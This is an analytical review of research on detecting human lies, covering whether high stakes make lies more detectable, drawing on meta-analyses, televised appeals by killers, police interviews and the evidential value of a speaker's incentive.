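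DePaulo was testing her own hypothesis, and the result depended on how she and Bond compared motivated and unmotivated speakers. In 20 of the studies, experimenters varied the speakers' motivation. Across the 42 comparisons from these studies, judges were more accurate with motivated speakers by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. These are standard deviations of the judges' scores, not of the speakers' behaviour, so the usual conversion from d to a percentage does not apply. Another result in the meta-analysis allows a rough conversion. Judges who had previously seen or heard a speaker were right 55.9% of the time and other judges 52.3%, a difference that Bond and DePaulo express as 0.24. On that scale, 0.17 is about two or three percentage points.

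This is the best evidence that motivation makes lies easier to detect, because the procedure within each study was otherwise much the same for both groups of speakers. But the estimate of 0.17 is less precise than its 95% confidence interval (0.12 to 0.22) suggests, because the interval reflects the number of judges, not the number of speakers. A hundred judges who watch the same eight motivated liars can establish that those eight are easy to detect, but not that motivated liars in general are. Bond and DePaulo also give a single average for all channels, so it cannot be used to test DePaulo's prediction that motivated lies are harder to detect in a transcript.

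The comparison between studies did not show that motivated lies are easier to detect. Judges were right 53.9% of the time in the 125 samples with motivated speakers and 53.4% in the 177 without. The 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the reported test, runs from about −0.5 to 1.4 points, which excludes a gain of two or three points. On a second measure, which also covers judges who used rating scales, judges did slightly better with unmotivated speakers. That difference disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for the channel, the speakers' preparation and several other features of the studies.

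The two comparisons may disagree because they cover different kinds of motivation. Hartwig and Bond point out that the motivated group in the comparison between studies included suspects in serious crimes, and that truthful suspects also had a great deal to lose. Laboratory incentives such as the claim about careers give people a reason to care about being believed only when they lie.

Preparation may also affect how easily lies are detected. In experiments that varied it, judges were 0.14 standard deviations less accurate with prepared speakers, which is almost enough to cancel the effect of motivation. Experimenters can give everyone the same time to prepare, but outside the laboratory, liars with a lot at stake are likely to use whatever time they have.

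### More suspicion without more accuracy

Motivation did make speakers seem less honest. In the comparison between studies, judges called 57.2% of statements truthful when speakers had no special motivation and 53.4% when they did. The difference depended on seeing the speaker. On silent video, the figure fell from 54.4% to 46.8%, while judges who only heard the speakers were no more suspicious of the motivated ones.

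Greater suspicion can easily be mistaken for better lie detection. The table below shows the results for lies and truths separately. The last two columns are calculated by assuming that half of the statements were lies, as in most of the experiments. For silent video, the table uses the average accuracy of 50.5% for both groups.

| Speakers | Called truthful | Correct overall | Lies recognised | Truths believed |
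|---|---|---|---|---|
| All channels, unmotivated | 57.2% | 53.4% | 46% | 61% |
| All channels, motivated | 53.4% | 53.9% | 50% | 57% |
| Silent video, unmotivated | 54.4% | 50.5% | 46% | 55% |
| Silent video, motivated | 46.8% | 50.5% | 54% | 47% |

Motivation raised the share of lies that judges detected from 46% to 50%, or from 46% to 54% on silent video. But judges also disbelieved more of the honest speakers when those speakers were motivated, so a judgment of "lie" was no more reliable. Across all channels, about 54% of the people whom judges called liars were lying, whether or not the speakers were motivated.

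Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates changes in accuracy from changes in suspicion. Its measure of accuracy, d′, converts the share of lies called lies and the share of truths called lies into positions on a normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. If judges only become more suspicious, both positions rise by the same amount and d′ stays the same. For the first two rows of the table, d′ is 0.17 without motivation and 0.19 with it, a negligible difference.

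The same problem affects comparisons between any two studies. In the 207 samples where Bond and DePaulo could separate the results for lies and truths, judges who recognised more lies also believed fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). Using overall accuracy does not always solve the problem, because it depends on the proportion of statements that are lies. If four statements in five were lies, the change in suspicion across all channels would raise accuracy from about 49% to 52%, although judges would be hardly any better at telling lies from truths.

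Bond and DePaulo attribute the suspicion to what they call a double standard. People excuse their own lies as trivial but imagine other liars as tormented by guilt and fear, so they disbelieve anyone who looks anxious. A speaker who badly wants to be believed may look anxious for fear that she won't be. In their view, high stakes do not make most liars feel guiltier, because a lie is easier to justify when a lot depends on it.

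This fits the difference between the channels, since the popular image of a liar fidgeting and looking away is mostly visual. It fits less well with the 42 experimental comparisons, in which motivation did help judges separate lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo also inferred the speakers' fear rather than measuring it. The change in suspicion may be smaller than it appears in the table. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, judges called 57.2% of unmotivated statements and 55.7% of motivated ones truthful.

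### Police officers and high-stakes lies

The main evidence that high-stakes lies are easier to detect comes from police officers. O'Sullivan, Frank, Hurley and colleagues (2009), in *Police Lie Detection Accuracy*, compared 31 groups of officers from 23 studies in eight countries. Officers were significantly more accurate when judging high-stakes lies. The researchers argue that police often do badly in experiments because the lies they are shown are unlike those they meet at work.

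In Bond and DePaulo's collection of studies, police and other experts did no better than other people who judged the same recordings, but it is reasonable to object that most of those recordings may have held nothing for an expert to notice. However, the comparison between officers' results on high-stakes and low-stakes lies is weaker than it seems. Different officers took different tests, so the recordings could have differed in length, questioning and picture quality as well as in stakes. The definition of high stakes was also broad. A lie counted if it carried substantial rewards or punishments, or if it was personally involving, which might describe a student defending a cherished opinion.

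The number of police groups is also a poor guide to the number of liars, because researchers often reuse recordings. The 384 samples of judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis assessed only 177 sets of speakers, and 13 of the samples assessed the same set. If several police groups watched the same few transparent liars, those liars would raise every group's score.

Studies of real high-stakes lies have produced conflicting results, as one would expect if accuracy depends heavily on the particular speakers. In *High stakes lies*, police officers averaged 72% accuracy and other observers 68% when judging 36 real-life videos. But *The truth about lies* (Porter and ten Brinke, 2010) describes officers who did no better than chance when judging relatives' televised pleas for missing people. Porter and ten Brinke add that stakes also affect the judge. In one of their experiments, judges who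 were too eager to catch liars became less accurate and more confident.

In *The ability to detect deceit generalizes across different types of high-stake lies* (1997), Frank and Ekman found that people who were good at detecting one kind of high-stakes lie also tended to be good at detecting another, and that good lie detectors tended to be good at recognising very brief facial expressions. They concluded that emotional clues probably gave the liars away, and offered this as a reason why high-stakes lies should be easier to detect. Their results suggest that some judges can use such clues, but a correlation among people who all judged high-stakes lies cannot show that those lies are easier to detect than trivial ones.

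Microexpressions may also be too rare to help much in detecting lies. Porter and ten Brinke coded nearly 700 genuine and faked emotional expressions and found microexpressions in only 2%, including some of the genuine ones.

### Predicting lies from several cues

Human judges may overlook evidence of lying, so Hartwig and Bond looked at how well researchers could predict lying from two or more measured cues, regardless of observers' judgments.

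Suppose a researcher scores every lie as 1 and every truth as 0, and measures the pitch, pauses and number of details in each statement. Regression weights the three cues so that their weighted sum matches the scores as closely as possible. The multiple correlation, R, is the correlation between that sum and the scores. It would be 0 if the cues were useless and 1 if the sum separated lies from truths perfectly. Squaring R gives the share of the variation in the scores that the cues account for, so an R of 0.52 means they account for 27%.

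If strong motivation makes lies more detectable, R should be highest where speakers had most to lose. Hartwig and Bond found no such pattern.

| Speakers' motivation | Samples | R |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 0.55 |
| Moderate | 41 | 0.48 |
| None beyond the experimenter's instruction | 86 | 0.54 |

The differences among the three groups were not significant, since the test statistic was 2.31 and needed to exceed 5.99. Lies told under moderate motivation, which covers most laboratory incentives, were slightly harder to predict than lies told with no incentive. Lies told with strong emotion were not reliably easier to predict than others (0.55 against 0.51), nor were lies by non-students compared with those by students (0.55 against 0.50). Controlling for all these factors at once did not change the result for motivation.

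Overfitting makes these values too high as estimates of how well anyone could detect new lies, especially when there are many cues and few statements. The correction has two steps. The first estimates how strongly the best possible weights would predict lying in the whole population:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − p − 1)

Here N is the sample size and p the number of cues. The second step lowers the estimate again because a researcher's weights are fitted to her sample and so are never the best possible ones. Hartwig and Bond put the average values from their collection into these formulas. With about 147 statements and 10.6 cues per sample, R² falls from 0.27 to 0.22 and then to 0.17, which gives a correlation of 0.42 and an accuracy of 68%.

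One unusual study affects this correction a good deal. In a 2009 dissertation, Enos used 255 features of speech to predict lying in 8,406 utterances by only 32 people. Leaving this study out hardly changes R, as Hartwig and Bond note, but it lowers the average sample size to about 90, which gives a corrected correlation of roughly 0.38 and an accuracy of 66%. Statements by one person are not independent, so N could instead count speakers. The average is then about 64, the correlation 0.31 and the accuracy 63%.

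So 68% is probably too high, though any of these figures is well above the 54% that human judges achieve. The formula has a large advantage over them because the researcher who builds it already has many similar statements and knows which are lies, whereas a detective meeting a suspect for the first time has no such set to work from.

### What each theory predicts for truth tellers

The leakage hypothesis and context overshadowing differ mainly over how high stakes affect honest people. According to the leakage hypothesis, high stakes affect liars more than honest speakers. If so, R should rise with the stakes, and human judges should recognise more lies without disbelieving more truths.

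Context overshadowing is the idea that high stakes affect liars and truth tellers alike. If this is right, R should stay the same when stakes are high, and judges should become more suspicious of both groups but no more accurate. Hartwig and Bond, who credit the idea to Vrij, suggest that it could explain their result.

R alone could not establish this, because it measures only how well the cues separate liars from truth tellers and would be just as constant if high stakes affected no one. The results for human judges suggest that honest speakers do come across differently when they are motivated. Together, the two meta-analyses fit context overshadowing better than leakage, although the evidence about honest speakers rests on a change in suspicion that shrank to 1.5 points after adjustment.

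Defenders of leakage could argue that two effects may have cancelled out. If motivation exposed liars through their voices and faces but made their words more convincing, as DePaulo predicted, a formula that used both kinds of cue might detect motivated lies no better than unmotivated ones. To test this, Hartwig and Bond would have needed to compare how motivation affected formulas that used only nonverbal cues and formulas that used only words.

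### How much the null result can rule out

The comparison was imprecise because it included only 16 samples of highly motivated speakers. Based on the reported test, the true R for such speakers could plausibly be between about 0.44 and 0.65, compared with 0.52 for other speakers. Before correction for overfitting, that range corresponds to an accuracy between 69% and 80%, compared with 73%. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect of high stakes, but it is compatible with the gain of two or three points that human judges showed in experiments.

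A bigger problem is that much of the high-motivation research examined words, whereas the leakage hypothesis concerns emotion that shows in the face, body and voice. Judging by the titles that Hartwig and Bond list, at least nine of the 16 samples used methods for analysing language or the content of an account, and these nine supplied about three-quarters of the data. One study looked for fraud in companies' financial statements. An executive who falsifies accounts may well be frightened, but readers of the statements can't see or hear that fear.

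With weights like those Hartwig and Bond used, the remaining seven samples, some of which may also have used verbal cues, average about 0.68, compared with about 0.43 for the nine samples based on words. We would expect this difference if high stakes expose liars mostly through their manner. But the seven samples were smaller on average, so overfitting inflated their results more, and one had a sample size of just six. It is also easy to find a striking split in 16 numbers after looking at them. At most, the difference is a reason to repeat the analysis with nonverbal cues alone.

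The high-motivation lies were also all unsanctioned and told in natural settings, so no statistical adjustment could separate the effect of the stakes from that of the setting. If people who choose to lie are better at it than students who are told to, their skill could hide an increase in leakage. Hartwig and Bond also coded all 16 high-motivation samples as involving strong emotion. Only 28 samples had that code, so their finding about strong emotion largely repeats their finding about motivation.

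Individual results vary widely, although Hartwig and Bond describe detectability as stable across settings. Among highly motivated speakers, R ranged from 0.32 to 0.93. Across the whole collection, even after allowing for chance, about 95% of the true values should fall between 0.21 and 0.74. Hartwig and Bond call detectability stable because this variation is small relative to the average effect. By that standard, lie detection was more consistent than 300 of 355 other topics in social psychology. But the comparison is biased in R's favor, because overfitting raises its average and because R can never fall below zero, which leaves it less room to vary than an effect that can reverse.

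The rules for including studies may have affected the result too. Hartwig and Bond left out predictions from machine learning and from stepwise regression, in which a computer picks the cues that happen to work best. Excluding stepwise regression is easy to defend because the method exaggerates accuracy. But if high-stakes lies involve complicated patterns, such as a rise in pitch that matters only when the speaker also stops moving, a learning algorithm would be more likely to detect them than a weighted sum of cues. An algorithm that succeeded with new speakers would be better evidence of leakage than any R in the collection.

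Porter and ten Brinke suggest that serious lies may differ from trivial ones in kind as well as in degree, so that high stakes change which behaviours give a liar away. Comparing values of R would not reveal such a change, because each sample had its own formula. Hartwig and Bond acknowledge that their analysis does not address the question.

Porter and ten Brinke illustrate the point with the gestures that accompany speech, which liars in the 2003 meta-analysis used slightly less than truth tellers. In a television interview, Saddam Hussein gestured much less when he lied. Bill Clinton wagged his finger repeatedly as he denied his affair with Monica Lewinsky. Both men had a great deal at stake, so comparing them shows how much liars differ but can't show how stakes change a liar's behaviour.

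A better test would be to build a lie-detection formula from students' trivial lies and truths, then apply it with the same weights to statements by people with a lot to lose. If the cues are the same, the formula should work about as well on these statements as on those of new students. If it fails but a formula built from other high-stakes statements succeeds, the cues differ, and training police officers on laboratory lies would teach them to look for the wrong behaviour.

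## Evidence from criminal cases and public appeals

Ekman, Frank, O'Sullivan and others argue that cues to deception are faint in laboratory studies because the lies are trivial and liars feel too little emotion for it to show. In *Cry Me a River*, ten Brinke and Porter (2012) consider a man who appeals on television for the safe return of the wife he has murdered. He has to hide what he feels, fake grief, keep his story straight and think about what will happen if he is caught, so if high stakes give any liar away, they should give him away.

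In 1991 Ekman and colleagues suggested that Ekman's older view, that the hands and legs give liars away, may hold only when a moderate amount is at stake. They predicted that when a great deal is at stake, people would suppress everything they can, including most movements, stumbles and obvious expressions, leaving voice pitch and small facial movements to give them away. High stakes would then weaken most cues and strengthen a few, which fits the 2003 meta-analysis quite well, since pitch was the only cue that became much stronger with an incentive. But Ekman and colleagues wrote that the idea had not yet been tested in studies that varied the stakes over a wide range, and the later studies of real crimes do not vary them at all.

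### Relatives who plead for help

Ten Brinke and Porter collected news footage of 78 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States who had pleaded for a missing relative's return or for information about a relative's killer. Thirty-five of them had been involved in killing the relative. Without knowing who these 35 were, coders classified the expression on the upper and lower face in each of 74,731 video frames. They also recorded blinks, gestures and glances away, and a computer program counted words of different types.

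Much of what a killer says in such a plea may be true, including his description of the victim. The most important lie comes in the direct appeal, when he asks the victim to make contact, a captor to let her go, or the public to help find her. Fifty-two of the speakers made a direct appeal, and half of them were killers.

| During the direct appeal | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Showed surprise in the upper face | 19% | 58% |
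| Showed happiness in the lower face (a smirk) | 23% | 50% |
| Average number of words | 45 | 22 |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 5.5% | 13.9% |
| Blinks per minute | 30 | 42 |
| Time spent looking away | 14% | 28% |

The differences in blinking and looking away were not statistically significant. Ten Brinke and Porter think the surprised expressions were failed attempts to look sad. Anyone can raise their eyebrows, but a sad expression requires raising only the inner ends, which is hard to do deliberately. The smirks might have shown satisfaction at the victim's death, or they might have been nervous laughter. Microexpressions, defined here as lasting a fifth of a second or less, were rare and about equally common in honest and deceptive appeals.

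A formula that combined surprise, smirks, number of words and tentative words classified 47 of the 52 speakers correctly, or 90%. Ten Brinke and Porter chose these four behaviours because they differed between the honest and deceptive speakers in this sample, and then fitted the weights to the same sample, so the 90% shows only how well the formula fits these speakers. They acknowledge that other researchers need to test the cues on larger samples and other kinds of lie.

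Two of the four cues were verbal, and both were strong. From the reported averages, d is about 1.1 for tentative words and −0.8 for the number of words. That is awkward for DePaulo, who expected strong motivation to improve a liar's words, and for Ekman's 1991 proposal, which counts words among the things that a desperate liar can control. (The result for tentative words partly reflects how briefly the killers spoke. At these average lengths, a killer used about three tentative words and an honest speaker about two and a half.)

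The honest and deceptive speakers also differed in their relationship to the person they were appealing for. Fourteen of the 26 killers who made direct appeals had killed a spouse or partner. None of the 26 honest speakers was appealing for a spouse or partner, and most were appealing for a child or parent. Someone who ignored behaviour and judged every spouse or partner a liar and everyone else honest would have been right about 40 of the 52 speakers (77%). An innocent husband might show distress differently from an innocent mother, so some of the cues may reflect the relationship rather than deception.

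Even among mothers, the comparison would not separate the effects of lying from those of grief. An honest mother is frightened for her child in a way that a mother who has killed her child is not. If the killer confessed on television instead of lying, she might still look less distressed than the honest mother. Their stakes also differ, because the killer is trying to avoid prison, while the honest mother wants her child back and may hardly be thinking about whether viewers believe her.

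Ten Brinke and Porter also describe a one-day workshop that taught these findings to psychologists and raised their accuracy from 46% to 81%. But the test used videos of the same speakers the cues came from, so the improvement shows only that people can learn to see those cues in those speakers. The result before training is more informative, because the psychologists were judging lies told to conceal a murder and still did no better than chance.

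### A second set of appeals

In *High stakes lies*, Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft (2014) examined 16 honest and 16 deceptive appeals from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In each group, ten of the relatives were missing at the time and six were known to be dead. This balance matters because people whose relative is known to be dead have no reason to express hope of finding them alive.

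Deceptive speakers used more vague or uncertain language, looked away more and shook their heads more. Honest speakers more often expressed hope, spoke lovingly about the relative, and mentioned how people normally feel or behave, as in "any parent knows how we feel". The researchers classified each speaker by the majority of these six cues, and got 25 of the 32 right (78%) and four wrong, with three left unclassified.

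Deceptive speakers were vaguer, which matches ten Brinke and Porter's result for tentative words. Vagueness is the cue most likely to generalise to new appeals, though both teams used news footage from some of the same countries and may have included some of the same cases. The 78% figure is less convincing because the researchers began with about 20 possible cues, kept the six that were significant in these appeals, and used the same speakers' averages as the cut-offs. They had also noticed the references to normal feelings while examining these appeals. They acknowledge that cues chosen this way are bound to distinguish the speakers they came from.

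Eight of the honest speakers read out a prepared statement, but only one of the deceptive speakers did. The gaze analysis excluded these nine, along with speakers whose eyes were not clearly visible. Looking away was the most accurate single cue, at 79%, but that figure is based on about 20 people, no more than eight of them honest. The word analysis included the prepared statements, and people are likely to sound less vague when reading a statement than when speaking without preparation. Classifying everyone who read a statement as honest and everyone else as deceptive would be correct for 23 of the 32 speakers, or 72%.

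Wright Whelan and colleagues suggest that some of the cues reflect the killer's relationship with the victim rather than fear or guilt. A man who has just murdered his wife may have little love to express. He also does not want the public's help, so he has less reason to look into the camera. These explanations are sensible, but they imply that the cues might not appear in other kinds of high-stakes lies. An earlier study by Wright Whelan supports this. False appealers seemed to have higher voices, hesitate more and look away more than honest ones, but none of the cues she examined distinguished false confessions from true ones.

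### How researchers know who lied

Researchers who study criminal cases have to work out who lied, whereas in an experiment they know because they assigned people to lie. A verdict alone is not enough because courts make mistakes, so both teams required overwhelming evidence, such as the victim's blood in the speaker's car, security footage, or a confession that the speaker never withdrew. Among the 35 killers in ten Brinke and Porter's study, 14 had confessed and seven had led police to the body. For most of the honest speakers, somebody else had been convicted on similar evidence. For the rest, the speaker's relative had been abducted and was found alive, had died by suicide, or had disappeared without any crime.

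These rules make it unlikely that many speakers were in the wrong group, but the samples still leave out killers who were never convicted. If a man's televised plea strikes detectives as false, they may search his house sooner and find evidence. A killer who seems sincere may have time to destroy the evidence and avoid conviction. The samples would then contain too many poor liars, and the cues would look stronger than they are among killers in general. The size of this bias depends on how often a suspicious manner prompts an investigation, which is hard to find out. Some convincing liars do get caught. Michael White, a Canadian who pleaded tearfully for his pregnant wife, fooled even her mother before a court convicted him of murder.

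### Suspects in police interviews

Police interviews allow a better comparison, because a guilty suspect often tells the truth about some things and lies about others. In *Detecting true lies*, Mann, Vrij and Bull showed 99 police officers videos of real suspects doing both. Vrij (2004) reports that the officers were right 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for professional lie catchers in ten laboratory studies.

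This ten-point advantage is some of the better evidence that serious lies are easier to detect. However, the suspects and the students in the laboratory studies differed in much more than their stakes, including what they lied about and probably how well they lied. The number of officers also doesn't show whether these suspects were typical. More accurate officers tended to mention cues in the suspect's story, while those who mentioned popular signs of lying, such as fidgeting, tended to do worse. Leaked emotion therefore seems unlikely to explain the officers' success.

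The same researchers had analysed the behaviour of 16 suspects, using forensic evidence and reliable witnesses to establish when each was lying. Comparing each suspect's lies with their own truthful statements controls for differences in personality and in general fear of the police. When they lied, the suspects paused for longer and blinked less, but they did not make less eye contact. Their behaviour also varied a great deal between individuals.

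If high stakes make fear leak out, people with so much to lose should have looked nervous. Their pauses suggest they were thinking hard instead. A defender of the leakage theory could reply that telling the truth was frightening too, since a suspect's honest answers may also incriminate him. That is fair, but it comes close to saying that high stakes affect lies and truths alike.

The findings on blinking also conflict. The suspects blinked less when lying, while the killers who pleaded on television blinked, if anything, more than honest relatives. Wright Whelan and colleagues describe a similar conflict over tension: liars seemed more tense than truth tellers in one study of real-life lies, but police suspects in another seemed more tense when telling the truth. High stakes alone evidently do not determine how liars appear.

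### Serious lies in the laboratory

Ekman and colleagues studied nurses who had an unusually strong career incentive to hide their feelings. The dean of their nursing school had invited them to take part, and they believed that controlling their emotions during upsetting procedures would matter in their work. Each of the 31 women watched a pleasant film and described her feelings honestly to an interviewer who could not see the screen. She then watched a film of burns and amputations while pretending that it was pleasant.

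The 86% accuracy reported for this study applies only to the 22 women whom the researchers could classify from their smiles and pitch, 19 of them correctly. They could not classify the other nine, because the measures conflicted or did not differ enough between the two interviews. They therefore classified 19 of all 31 women correctly, or 61%. The researchers also used earlier analyses of many of the same women to decide which direction of change would count as a sign of lying.

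Average pitch rose from 221 to 228 hertz, or about a third of the standard deviation between women. Lying may not have caused this rise, because the women were also watching a film of amputations. On a nine-point scale, they rated their pleasant feelings at 7.6 during the first film and 1.1 during this one. Ekman and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of lying from those of emotion. They also always held the honest interview first, because distress from the unpleasant film had lingered in pilot tests. A group of nurses who watched the amputations and honestly described their disgust would have shown how much of the change came from the film.

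The incentive also differed between the two interviews. The researchers had presented the honest interview as a practice session, so the women had a strong reason to perform well only when they lied.

In 1997, Frank and Ekman compared how well judges detected two kinds of high-stakes lie, one about a mock theft and the other about the liar's opinions. Their experiments cannot show that stakes matter either, because neither situation had a low-stakes version.

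### The defence of clusters

In a 2023 defence of nonverbal cues in the *Journal of Nonverbal Behavior*, Matsumoto and Wilson argue that researchers have been wrong to examine behaviours one at a time. People put only some of their thoughts and feelings into words, they say, and the rest may show in different places. One liar might show fear in the face, another might show it in the voice, and a third might hesitate over an invented detail. Each cue would then be weak on average, even if most liars showed at least one. Ekman's study of nurses offers some support, since pitch identified eight women who couldn't be classified by their smiles, and smiles identified four who couldn't be classified by pitch.

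Matsumoto and Wilson cite many studies in which combinations of behaviours separated liars from truth tellers, but some of these studies are not mainly about nonverbal behaviour. Four of the six cues that Wright Whelan and colleagues used to classify appeals were verbal, as were two of the four in ten Brinke and Porter's formula. The 68% accuracy that Matsumoto and Wilson take from Hartwig and Bond also comes from studies that included many verbal cues. In a footnote, Matsumoto and Wilson respond to Hartwig and Bond's finding that context made no difference by noting that it came from combinations of cues. That is a poor reason to discount the finding, since Matsumoto and Wilson are defending the use of combinations.

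One of the main studies they rely on is *Clusters of Nonverbal Behavior Differentiate Truths and Lies about Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2020). The researchers randomly assigned 226 people from the San Francisco and Buffalo areas either to steal a $100 cheque or not. Before any theft, everyone went through a security checkpoint and answered questions for about two minutes. Participants would earn extra money and leave early if the interviewer believed them; otherwise, they would get no extra money and have to stay longer. Liars and truth tellers therefore had the same reason to be convincing, which is a clear improvement on the nurses' experiment.

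Using one type of behaviour at a time, the researchers classified between 57% and 60% of people correctly. Combining face, gestures, body and voice raised this to 76%. The formula started with 21 behaviours, and a computer discarded the less useful ones. The analysis of body movements covered only about 123 people. With that many people, a formula that used 21 behaviours unrelated to deception would typically seem right about 67% of the time. The combination probably contains some real information, but it would be less than 76% accurate on new people.

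The choice of behaviours is a further reason for caution. Liars showed more fear than truth tellers when the researchers examined fear by itself, but the final formula left out fear and included disgust, which had not differed reliably by itself. Truth tellers also tended to take longer to answer, the opposite of what the 2003 meta-analysis found for speakers with an identity-relevant incentive. Matsumoto and Wilson acknowledge in another footnote that large sets of behaviours produce false positives and formulas that may not generalise.

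Matsumoto and Hwang's case for microexpressions depends partly on extending how long a microexpression can last. In another paper, they found that expressions shorter than a fifth of a second were very rare. When they raised the limit to between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, liars and truth tellers did differ, and liars showed more of these expressions on questions they had to lie about than on neutral ones. The longer limit is defensible because ordinary expressions last at least two-thirds of a second. But trying several limits makes a chance difference more likely, so the result needs confirming with the limit fixed in advance. That paper, the 2020 paper and another from 2018 all draw on the same experiment, so they are not three separate confirmations.

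A more modest and stronger part of the defence is Matsumoto and Wilson's position that no behaviour proves a lie, and that an interviewer should treat a change in expression as a reason to ask more questions. Ekman and colleagues gave similar advice in 1991, calling their own error rate unacceptable wherever a wrong judgment would have serious consequences. Used this way, a weak cue does less harm, although an innocent person may still face extra questioning. To show that the advice helps, researchers would need to compare interviewers who follow up on nonverbal behaviour with interviewers who ask as many extra questions without relying on it.

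Many of the strongest supporters of nonverbal cues earn money from teaching people to read them. Hwang, Matsumoto and Wilson work for the training company Humintell. The website that carries Paul Ekman's *Deception Detection* articles sells tools for learning to spot microexpressions. This does not make their results wrong, but it is a good reason for outside researchers to repeat their studies, especially where the results depend on choices such as how brief an expression must be to count as a microexpression.

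Matsumoto and Hwang's experiment also lacks a low-stakes group. Participants rated the consequences of the judgment at an average of 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, barely above the midpoint, and the researchers compared this average only with the lowest point of the scale. The researchers randomly assigned participants to lie or tell the truth. If they had also told half of each group that the interviewer's verdict would not affect their pay or how long they had to stay, they could have measured whether the stakes increased the differences between liars and truth tellers.

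## The incentive itself as evidence of lying

In the research so far, observers had to judge speakers by behaviour that the stakes might have affected. An observer who knows what a speaker stands to gain could use that knowledge directly as evidence. If a lie would get the speaker out of trouble and the truth would not, that incentive may be better evidence of lying than anything in her voice or face.

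Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, tested this idea in three experiments with American undergraduates.

### An incentive that predicted every lie

To make the recordings, 32 pairs of students came to the laboratory. One member of each pair, the speaker, named her favourite and least favourite high-school courses, then spent 15 minutes watching a clock. The other member, the instructor, then asked her on camera to describe one of the two courses. The instructor told her that she could claim to like or dislike it, but that one answer would be better for the experiment. She could leave at once with full credit if she gave that answer, but would have to watch the clock for another 15 minutes if she gave the other.

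For half of the speakers, the convenient answer was a lie, such as claiming to dislike their favourite course, and for the other half it was the truth. All 32 speakers gave the convenient answer, so the incentive predicted whether each one lied.

In the first experiment, judges watched each instructor explain the choice and then watched the speaker describe the course. They were almost always right about who had lied, but the speakers may just have been poor liars. In the second experiment, judges therefore saw the instructors and speakers separately, never an instructor with the speaker he had instructed. The third experiment was similar, except that the speakers appeared on silent video and a second group of judges saw each speaker right after the matching instructor.

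| Experiment | What the judges saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incentive, then speaker with sound | 99.1% |
| 2 | Speaker with sound | 58.4% |
| 2 | Incentive only | 97.3% |
| 3 | Speaker on silent video | 50.6% |
| 3 | Incentive only | 97.4% |
| 3 | Incentive, then speaker on silent video | 76.5% |

Judges who knew only the incentive did far better than judges who watched and listened to the speaker. They also did better than all 292 samples of judges with available accuracy rates in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, where the best sample reached 73%. High accuracy in a test like this therefore does not show that a judge, or a computer program, can detect lies from behaviour.

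The 97% figure depends on the experiment's design. It shows that the judges correctly expected students to tell a harmless lie rather than stare at a clock. If only 70% of the speakers had given the convenient answer, judges relying on the incentive would have been right 70% of the time. The lie was also sanctioned, and the instructor had told the speaker that it would help the experiment, so the incentive was close to a request. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that an incentive everyone follows is uncommon in real life.

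### When behaviour misled the judges

Most surprisingly, judges who knew the incentive and then watched the speaker on silent video were 21 percentage points less accurate than judges who knew only the incentive (last row of the table).

Bond and colleagues did not deliberately pair incentives to lie with honest-looking speakers, or incentives to be truthful with shifty ones, so we can only estimate how judges decided when incentive and behaviour conflicted. Judges who saw only the silent video were right about half of the time. If the judges who also knew the incentive formed similar impressions from the video, those impressions conflicted with the incentive in about half of the cases. These judges were wrong 24% of the time overall, so they must have trusted the speaker's behaviour over the incentive in nearly half of those conflicts.

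The judges made more mistakes about honest speakers. They believed 18% of the liars but called 29% of the truth tellers liars, even though the truth tellers had an incentive to tell the truth. This counts against the idea that judges thought their fellow students too principled to lie for a small reward, because their mistakes would then have been mostly about liars. Bond and colleagues conclude that people find supposed signs of lying so appealing that they rely on them over much better evidence.

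Bond and colleagues suggest that watching the speaker did no harm in the first experiment because judges who could hear her used her words to confirm what they had inferred from the incentive, and so paid less attention to her manner. A simpler explanation is that the instructor had already revealed whether the course was the speaker's favourite, so a judge who then heard her complain about her favourite course knew that she was lying. With the sound off, judges could not tell which answer she had given, so they looked for clues in her manner, which made their judgments worse.

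Judges neglect other useful information too. Bond and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Schul and others, who told judges that no more than a third of the events they would assess were deceptive. The judges could have been right at least 67% of the time by calling everything truthful, but they were right less than 60% of the time. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, discusses a theory that people adapt to the information they have and combine it by Bayesian reasoning, weighting each clue by how informative it is. The judges in Bond's third experiment fit that theory only if they greatly overestimated how much a silent face reveals.

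### How much a motive reveals

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be. Bond and colleagues cite experiments in which Levine and others found that people prefer to reach their goals honestly and may lie when honesty won't work. They also cite a 2005 study by the economist Uri Gneezy, in which people's willingness to lie depended on how much they would gain and how much the other person would lose.

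If Levine is right, a speaker with no reason to lie is probably telling the truth, but it does not follow that one with a reason is probably lying. In a hypothetical group of 200 speakers, half have an incentive to lie. Of those, 60% lie, compared with 5% of the rest.

| | Lie | Tell the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to lie | 60 | 40 |
| No incentive to lie | 5 | 95 |

Someone who judges every speaker with an incentive to be lying, and everyone else to be honest, is right about 155 of the 200, or 77.5%. Judging everyone honest would be right 67.5% of the time. Using a behaviour with a d of 0.5, which is stronger than any well-studied cue in the 2003 meta-analysis, would raise that 67.5% only to about 68%, even with the best cut-off. Using both the behaviour and the incentive would be right about 79% of the time, assuming the behaviour is equally informative in both groups. An observer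 who already knows who has an incentive therefore gains very little by watching for cues.

The rule misclassifies the 40 honest people who had something to gain by lying. They make up 30% of all the honest speakers and 40% of the people classified as liars. Watching them more closely may not correct the mistake, since motivated people tend to look less honest even when they are telling the truth.

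The rule also works only if people with an incentive usually lie. A motive can make a lie much more likely and still leave the speaker more likely to be honest than not. If 30 of them lie instead of 60, they are still six times as likely to lie as the other speakers, but the rule is right only 62.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for believing everybody.

The rule that anyone with an incentive to lie is lying can't separate liars from honest speakers when they all have the same incentive. If 60% of 200 such speakers lie, someone using the rule would judge all 200 to be lying. They would be right 60% of the time only because most of the speakers are lying, and they would be wrong about all 80 honest speakers.

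### Innocent people with the same motive

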